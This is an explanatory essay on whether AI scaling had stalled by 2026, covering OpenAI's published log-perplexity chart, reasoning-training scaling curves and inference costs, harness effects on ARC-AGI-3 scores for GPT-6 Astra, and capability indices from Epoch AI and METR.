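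On this account, GPT-5's smaller run is weak evidence about scaling, because it shows how OpenAI chose to use scarce chips, not what a larger run would have achieved. GPT-4.5 is better evidence, because OpenAI did make that model larger. But the disappointment was with what GPT-4.5 could do for its price, and it was released just as reasoning models were making every model without reasoning training look weak.

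If larger pretraining runs had stopped improving base models, new data centres would not have helped. If companies had only been short of chips, the models should have started to improve again once the data centres opened. Outsiders couldn't check which had happened, because companies kept their best models' training losses secret.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a chart of the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wrote it mainly to persuade AI companies to agree on limits, defined partly by log-perplexity, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. To make the case, he had to reveal numbers that OpenAI had kept from its competitors.

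The essay gives only a few exact scores. Readers, including the AI blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), took the rest from the chart.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-5.2 | Little different from GPT-4 | Read from the chart by thezvi |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Similar to each other | Read from the chart by thezvi |
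| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | OpenAI's text, which does not name the model |
| An unreleased internal model | A reported 0.73 | Read from the chart |

OpenAI's scores are much lower than the 1.94 and 1.81 in the Chinchilla example because they measure loss on computer code, which is more predictable than Chinchilla's general text. They are comparable only with other scores on the same test.

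The line falls from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, hardly moves for almost three years, then drops steeply in 2026. The 2026 drop, from 0.91 to 0.73, is more than twice the size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the internal model gives it about 48%.

Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes textbooks on language models, welcomed the chart as rare evidence from inside a secretive company that pretraining has not plateaued. Raschka (2026) makes the same case from the newest models in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. thezvi agrees that pretraining is improving again, starting with GPT-5.3, but points to the flat part of the chart. If GPT-5.2's base model was barely better than GPT-4's, then nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work after pretraining.

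On thezvi's reading, GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as a new base model, according to thezvi in *GPT-5.5*. So GPT-4.5, which people took as proof that scaling had hit a wall, was probably OpenAI's best predictor of code for around a year. The larger run seems to have lowered the loss much as scaling laws would suggest, but people were disappointed by how little they could do with the improvement.

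Microsoft soon provided a partial check. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, with OpenAI's permission. He said this was in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that another company's model can also do far better than GPT-4 on the test. The check isn't fully independent, because Microsoft reported its own score and holds a licence to OpenAI's models and technology until 2032.

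Microsoft's training run was also surprisingly small. MAI-2 Base is presumably the model in Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which trained on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4 took about 25,000 of the much slower A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If both runs kept their chips equally busy, Microsoft used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-4. At Chinchilla's rate, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. That could explain the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.819 only if all of the loss were reducible, so much of the fall probably came from better methods or more suitable training text.

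### How far to trust the record

The test data come from OpenAI's own code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot that it keeps out of training. The advantage of private code is that a model is less likely to have seen it on the internet, but it covers only one kind of text. Pachocki concedes, according to Free Press Journal, that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which saw little of it in training.

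The same problem could affect newer models in the opposite direction. Developers can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, even if it gets no better at anything else. According to zrss, code made up 55% of the text in a later stage of training for Microsoft's earlier base model. If OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5.2 and its 2026 models, some of the steep fall would reflect a greater emphasis on programming. A second test on ordinary prose would help settle this.

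Another concern, which thezvi mentions, is that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If a tokenizer splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens, there is more to predict in each one, so the score gets worse even if the model's predictions are just as good. OpenAI said that o200k needed about 1.1 times fewer tokens for English. If code shrank by the same proportion, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 1.00 with the new tokenizer instead of 0.91. The chart could therefore show a flat line between 2023 and 2025 even if models improved.

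However, a change of tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again after o200k, to one with shorter tokens. Suleyman says that Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so he calls the scores directly comparable. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggests *bits per byte*, which divides the total penalty by the file's size in bytes. That size is the same whichever tokenizer is used.

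Because the floor is unknown, the chart alone isn't enough to tell whether the gain since GPT-4 was modest or enormous. Going from 0.91 to 0.73 would remove 20% of the reducible loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were zero, 44% if it were 0.5, and 69% if it were 0.65. At Chinchilla's rate, where a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about half, and with no improvement in methods, those reductions would take about 4, 47 and 2,500 times as much compute. These multiples are illustrations rather than estimates, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general text rather than code.

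Pachocki expects smaller falls in log-perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. He may be right, since the hardest tokens would be the ones left to learn. But the idea makes his measure hard to prove wrong. A steady fall in log-perplexity would count as progress, but so could a slowdown, because someone could say that the model was near the floor and progressing faster than ever.

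Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. Random error seems an unlikely explanation. If the penalty varies by about 2 from one token to the next and the tokens are independent, a test of 100,000 tokens would fix the average to within about 0.006, far less than the fall of 0.18. A small test could still mislead if it consists mostly of a few kinds of program that the newer models happen to predict well.

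The dates may also exaggerate the steepness. Raschka's version of the chart places models by their release or evaluation date. A released model appears only after months of further training and safety testing, while an internal model can appear as soon as someone evaluates it. That would make the last few points closer together in time.

Even a perfectly measured log-perplexity would show only how well a model predicts. Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that has learned to predict people's mistakes will repeat them. Pachocki links certain scores to abilities, such as fluent conversation at 0.99 and productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, but he did so after seeing what the models could do and acknowledges that nobody could have known these links in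 advance. He now expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. thezvi accepts his account of the model at 0.76, which began producing new mathematics, but doubts that this shows the lower score caused the improvement. Many other things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time.

### Had scaling ended?

OpenAI's record is strong evidence that larger pretraining runs still produce better base models, contrary to what some people meant when they said that scaling had ended. The size of the fall in 2026 is debatable because of the tokenizer and the choice of code, but the fall would disappear only if all the known problems worked in the same direction, and Microsoft's score makes that less likely. The timing also fits a shortage of chips better than a limit on pretraining, since base models began improving again as the large data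 centres that companies had ordered in earlier years came into use.

Others meant that a larger run was no longer the best way to spend money. That was probably true for OpenAI in 2025. It had tried a larger model, then chose a smaller pretraining run for GPT-5, which became the more successful product. The claim holds up well for that year's prices, but it would have been a mistake to assume it would always be true.

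Sutskever's claim that progress would need new research has held up better than the headlines, although he made it only weeks before the curve began to fall again. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems that helped with the work, but it does not say how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from new training methods, 2026 looks a lot like the age of research he described, with the research done on very large computers.

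Believers in pretraining have a harder time explaining the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when log-perplexity hardly moved but OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of his measure, because step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

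## What reasoning training and tools add to a trained model

In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki explains how models can improve while their log-perplexity stays flat. He writes that pretraining gives a base model abilities that are hard to foresee, and that developers then use prompting, further training and reinforcement learning to bring out the ones they want. He calls this later work *elicitation*.

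Log-perplexity misses most of the effect of elicitation because the model predicts each token of a text that someone else wrote, without first writing anything of its own. Suppose a model is asked how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. If it has to answer immediately, it can use only the calculation that goes into the next token or two. Writing out its working lets it do more calculation with every token and read back each intermediate result. A model might therefore solve the problem only when it can write out its working, even though its parameters are the same in both cases.

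### Sixteen attempts at one problem

The correct answer is 533. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5 in that range, and subtracting both from 1,000 removes the 66 multiples of 15 twice, so 66 must be added back. Leaving out that last step gives 467, a tempting wrong answer.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had models attempt each training problem 16 times. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts at this problem end in 533. A simplified version of the training then goes like this:

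1. A checking program compares each final answer with 533 and gives the attempt a mark of 1 or 0.
2. The training software averages the marks, which gives 0.25, and subtracts the average from each one. A correct attempt now has a score of +0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25.
3. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely.
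4. The adjusted model attempts other problems, and may return to this one later.

In one of the correct attempts, the model might have tried its method on the numbers from 1 to 15. Subtracting the five multiples of 3 and the three multiples of 5 leaves 7, but a direct count gives 8, so the model looked for the mistake and found it. Engineers didn't have to teach it to test small cases. If attempts that include such checks reach the right answer more often, the training makes checks more common, on other problems too.

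The checker marks only the final answer, so the training also rewards a lucky guess or a bad argument that happens to end in 533. When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reasoning training therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason the quality of the base model still matters.

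"Elicitation" may understate what reasoning training and tools add to a model. Khatri and colleagues describe earlier work in which prolonged reinforcement learning produced ways of solving problems that went beyond the base model's abilities. It may be impossible to clearly distinguish an ability that training uncovered from one that it built from smaller parts. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the boundary between the stages of training.

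### A curve with a ceiling

For pretraining, researchers had scaling laws from 2020 onwards. Reasoning training had nothing comparable until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for a pattern, mostly with a small model of 8 billion parameters working on mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows:

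R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is that share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C is the compute spent on reasoning training.
- M is the amount of compute that achieves half of the possible gain.
- B controls how steep the curve is.

For example, a model might start at 20%, with B equal to 2 and the 61% ceiling that Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method.

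| Compute for reasoning training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| M | 40.5% |
| 2 × M | 52.8% |
| 4 × M | 58.6% |
| 8 × M | 60.4% |

The first doubling after the halfway point adds about 12 percentage points, the next adds 6 and the one after that adds less than 2. A company that extended this run would soon be spending money for almost no further improvement.

However, the ceiling can change. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by using more precise numbers in the calculations of the model's last layer. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reasoning-training compute. This makes larger pretraining runs and reasoning training seem less like alternatives, since a better base model gains more from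 the same reasoning training.

The formula predicted well within these experiments. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. But they tested the model mainly on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems. They also report gains on a separate mathematics competition, but a smooth curve for mathematics may not help a company much in predicting how reasoning training would improve legal work, where answers are much harder to check.

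### The price of thinking for longer

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reasoning training, and the other with the compute used for inference, as the model wrote longer chains of reasoning before answering.

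Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the charts closely. A hundredfold increase in inference took o1 from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, every further 10 points multiplies the cost by about 2.15. If an answer costs $1 when the model is 20% accurate, it costs:

| Accuracy | Cost per answer |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | $1 |
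| 30% | $2.15 |
| 50% | $10 |
| 70% | $46 |
| 80% | $100 |

Going from 20% to 30% adds $1.15 to the price of an answer, and going from 70% to 80% adds $54. This is probably because the easier problems need only a little extra reasoning, while the remaining ones need much more. Ord found a similar slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model and on ARC-AGI-1, although he notes that some combinations of model and test level off sooner.

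Accuracy rose more slowly with the compute used for o1's reasoning training. A hundredfold increase in that compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, roughly fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord concludes that these gains are expensive and hard to extend, partly because much of the benefit arrives only when the model writes more. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same output length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Unlike a training run, which the developer pays for once, those extra tokens cost money every time a customer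 asks a question.

His other reason is that increasing reasoning training added little to total compute only because it started from almost nothing. If reasoning training takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord thought other companies were not far behind, and expected at most one or two more jumps that needed little extra compute.

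He also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through reasoning training alone would take a million times the compute. This figure deserves less weight because it comes from multiplying the slopes in OpenAI's charts by separate estimates of how much inference can substitute for pretraining, one of which came from board games. A modest error in either would change the result enormously.

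### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from writing more, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely and chips improve. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

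Its main example is a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about a factor of three in eight months. That is equivalent to a factor of five a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The source also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work, so tests may exaggerate the fall in cost.

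Epoch AI also thinks Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on too little data, since he had to read slopes from a few points on charts that mostly lacked numbers. Training methods have also improved since o1. Khatri and colleagues' method produced a curve more than twice as steep as that of an older method DeepSeek had used. But a steeper curve reaches its ceiling sooner, so better methods help most when they also raise the ceiling, as some methods in the experiments did.

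Evidence from 2026 supports both sides, because they are largely talking about different costs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It says the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI cut its price per token by 20%, which explains only a small part of the saving, so the new model presumably used far fewer tokens. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show the kind of fall in cost that Epoch AI describes.

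Customers' bills have risen even though last year's tasks now cost less, because companies spend the savings, and more, on harder tasks. "We're outrunning the efficiency improvements," said Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box. He said that Box's early AI features used between 5,000 and 20,000 tokens on a task and that its latest ones might use 1 to 5 million (Kantrowitz, 2026, *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*).

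Events have done more than Epoch AI's arguments to weaken Ord's broader conclusion. He wrote in November 2025, when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and feared that the industry was losing its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's base models improved quickly again in 2026, according to its log-perplexity record. If Khatri and colleagues' result for a larger model holds at the largest scale, those better base models will also have made reasoning training more productive.

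### What a harness adds

Suppose a company asks a reasoning model to find out why two sales spreadsheets don't match. The harness gives the model **tools**, so it can have a program compare the rows instead of comparing thousands of numbers itself. The harness also supplies **memory**. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long job the harness saves notes to a file or replaces old material with a summary (*compaction*). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how coding harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also split a large project into tasks small enough for the model to handle.

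Checks and retries can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, raising the model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raised the share of jobs it finished from 12% to 82%. A harness can produce the same improvement without changing the model. If it detects every failed step and lets the model try once more, the chance of failing both times is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the check never misses an error and that a second attempt doesn't repeat the same mistake. Those assumptions are reasonable for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. A check on a legal memo is much less reliable, and a model that misread the contract once may well misread it again. Retries also use more inference, so some of the harness's improvement comes from extra compute.

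### Changing one thing at a time

When a company releases a new model together with a new harness, a higher score doesn't show which of them deserves the credit. The way to find out is to hold the model fixed and change the harness, then hold the harness fixed and change the model. Imagine that an experimenter gets these scores:

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
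| New model | 40% | 80% |

The new model adds 20 points with the old harness and 50 with the new one. The new harness adds 10 points to the old model and 40 to the new one, perhaps because only the new model is good enough to use the extra tools. So no single number describes how much of the 60-point gain came from the harness, and an experimenter can at most report all four scores.

The comparison should also record how much computation each setup uses, since a harness that allows ten retries will usually beat one that allows none. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), for example, runs four versions of a coding agent with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and counts the tokens each combination uses. Chance also affects results, because the same model can play the same game well one day and badly the next.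 *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of how much harnesses help on unfamiliar games and mazes, reports averages over repeated runs and cautions that a difference between two averages is not enough to establish statistical significance.

Both studies use a test called ARC-AGI-3, which also provides the clearest case of a harness changing a leading model's score.

### Games without instructions

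ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It uses simple video games instead of the static puzzles in Chollet's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

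The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games in which players have to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the block has to reach a corner. The next level might add a moving shape that destroys the block. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. ARC Prize published 25 of the easier games and kept 110 private, 55 of which it uses to test commercial models.

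ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it on their first encounter. A typical person might not finish all of them.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical successful human. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. If the model took 100, it scores 1%. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time before it moves. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

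Under these rules, a model's score can look much worse than its play. A model that finishes the first three of the five levels, using twice as many actions as the human on each, scores 25% of 6/15, or 10%. The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get that score by playing the first level perfectly in about one game out of 13 and scoring zero on everything else.

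Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Part of the rise could come from developers training their models on similar games, a danger that *ARC-AGI-3* discusses, though the private games are deliberately different from the published ones.

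### Harnesses built for the games

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. The harnesses either helped a great deal or didn't help at all. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

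The 97.1% result shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible actions once it had a suitable strategy, but the strategy didn't carry over to the task where it scored 0%. ARC Prize concluded that results from a harness with enough human advice measure the ingenuity of the harness's designers, and excluded such harnesses from its official scores.

In an extreme case, the harness can play without relying on the model at all. ARC Prize released one that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying moves that humans had made. Other developers' harnesses leave more to the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores on the public games from May 2026 that range from 5.2%, for a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code, to 38.1% for a team of six cooperating agents and 63.1% for another entry. Developers can report these scores themselves,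 and the list isn't a controlled experiment, but the range shows that a score means little without a description of the harness.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The argument over GPT-6 Astra concerns a harness that contains no such advice about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. After each action, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

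| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
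| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the harness raised the same model's best score by 37 points, while moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on the Standard harness added 55. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

On the Standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that reasons before moving wastes fewer moves. Astra was still expensive compared with people. If the best run covered each of the 55 games once, it cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

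One reading of the two scores is that the Standard harness kept Astra from using an ability it has. OpenAI made the same argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that Sol could solve open problems in mathematics yet did so badly at simple games. When it ran the test itself with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score tripled. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

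Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model do the same seems fair. The two features also help with any long task, unlike the Duke harness's advice about particular games. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, as one would expect if the Standard harness was making it work out the same things repeatedly.

The opposite reading is that OpenAI's software did part of the job. A long game requires choosing which observations to keep. With the Standard harness, the model makes that choice in notes anyone can read. With the adapter, a compaction system built by OpenAI does some of this work, and outsiders can't see the retained reasoning. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights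 the bottom row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort. That is 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

That row also fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, because a model that does little or no hidden reasoning has little to retain. Compaction or some other part of the adapter may matter more than the retained reasoning. ARC Prize compared two complete harnesses, so its results don't show how much each feature contributed. Testing Astra with each feature on its own would settle much of the argument.

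Some accounts oversimplify the dispute. The model keeps its notes between moves in the standard test, although Business Standard says the test strips out its memory after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats a concern that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the final version gave 99.9%. Both scores are in ARC Prize's table, at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI did choose the best of several results, but it was only 1.3 percentage points above the score in the draft.

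OpenAI's July result is similarly puzzling. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that its two settings put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16%. But tripling Sol's official 7.8% would give only about 23%. OpenAI presumably started from a higher score, perhaps on different games, so its result doesn't provide the missing fourth number for a comparison of two models and two harnesses.

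On balance, the view that the Standard harness hid some of Astra's ability seems stronger, because general-purpose memory can't supply the rules of a game the model has never seen, and Astra still had to discover them. But 99.9% is the score for Astra together with OpenAI's memory software, so it is the right number for a customer who will use both. Comparisons with earlier models should use 62.7%, and many news reports wrongly compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The improvement since March is enormous either way, since even 62.7% is more than 100 times the best score at launch.

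The distinction may matter less with time. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas in harnesses to be built into the models eventually. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting ordinary models and became part of o1. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Its list for November shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't name the harness used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer scores probably shouldn't be compared with 62.7% either.

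Astra also did well in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote three programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model wrote these tools itself. A weaker model with the same permission to run code might have gained very little from it.

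Games make these comparisons easy because a computer can score every move and an experimenter can replay the same level with a different harness. Office work is harder to test this way. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, according to Business Standard. That score reflects both the model's own ability and any help from its software. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this help could account for anywhere from none to most of the score.

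## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

A harness can change a model's score on one test by tens of points, and developers can train a model for a particular test. To track capability over several years, researchers therefore combine results from many tests or build one test with tasks that range in length from seconds to days. Even a reliable score only shows that a model can pass tests, so the claim that spending has made systems more useful also needs evidence from people using them at work.

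### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers give to different models. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because all models score near zero at first and near 100% later. As a result, hardly any single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

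This is possible because many models have scores on several benchmarks. Suppose models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a hard one. B connects the two, so Epoch AI can compare A with C even though they never faced the same questions. It looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores using an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

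- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- k controls how steeply scores rise around that point.

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.2, a model at 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. Each step is ten points of capability, but the last step adds only ten percentage points to the score. Anyone who followed only this benchmark would conclude that progress had slowed.

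Epoch AI set the scale's units arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

| Model | Release | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

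Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year.

Later figures come from the companies' own versions of the index. OpenAI puts the pace since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That estimate comes from an 11-week investigation of the company by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Outsiders can't check much of the work behind it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at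 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the acceleration may have come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

Combining benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of one bad test, but it doesn't correct a fault they all share. If nearly all of the benchmarks consist of well-defined problems with checkable answers, the index mostly measures performance on that kind of problem.

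### Tasks measured in human time

METR publishes a measure that is easier to picture, the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

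chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), by a formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling choices. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
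| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

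*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about four minutes and o1 about 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR published its newest results on 20 November, after adding much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

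The two series agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. By that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's 16.4. The agreement between the series makes it unlikely that the trend is a quirk of one method, though both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

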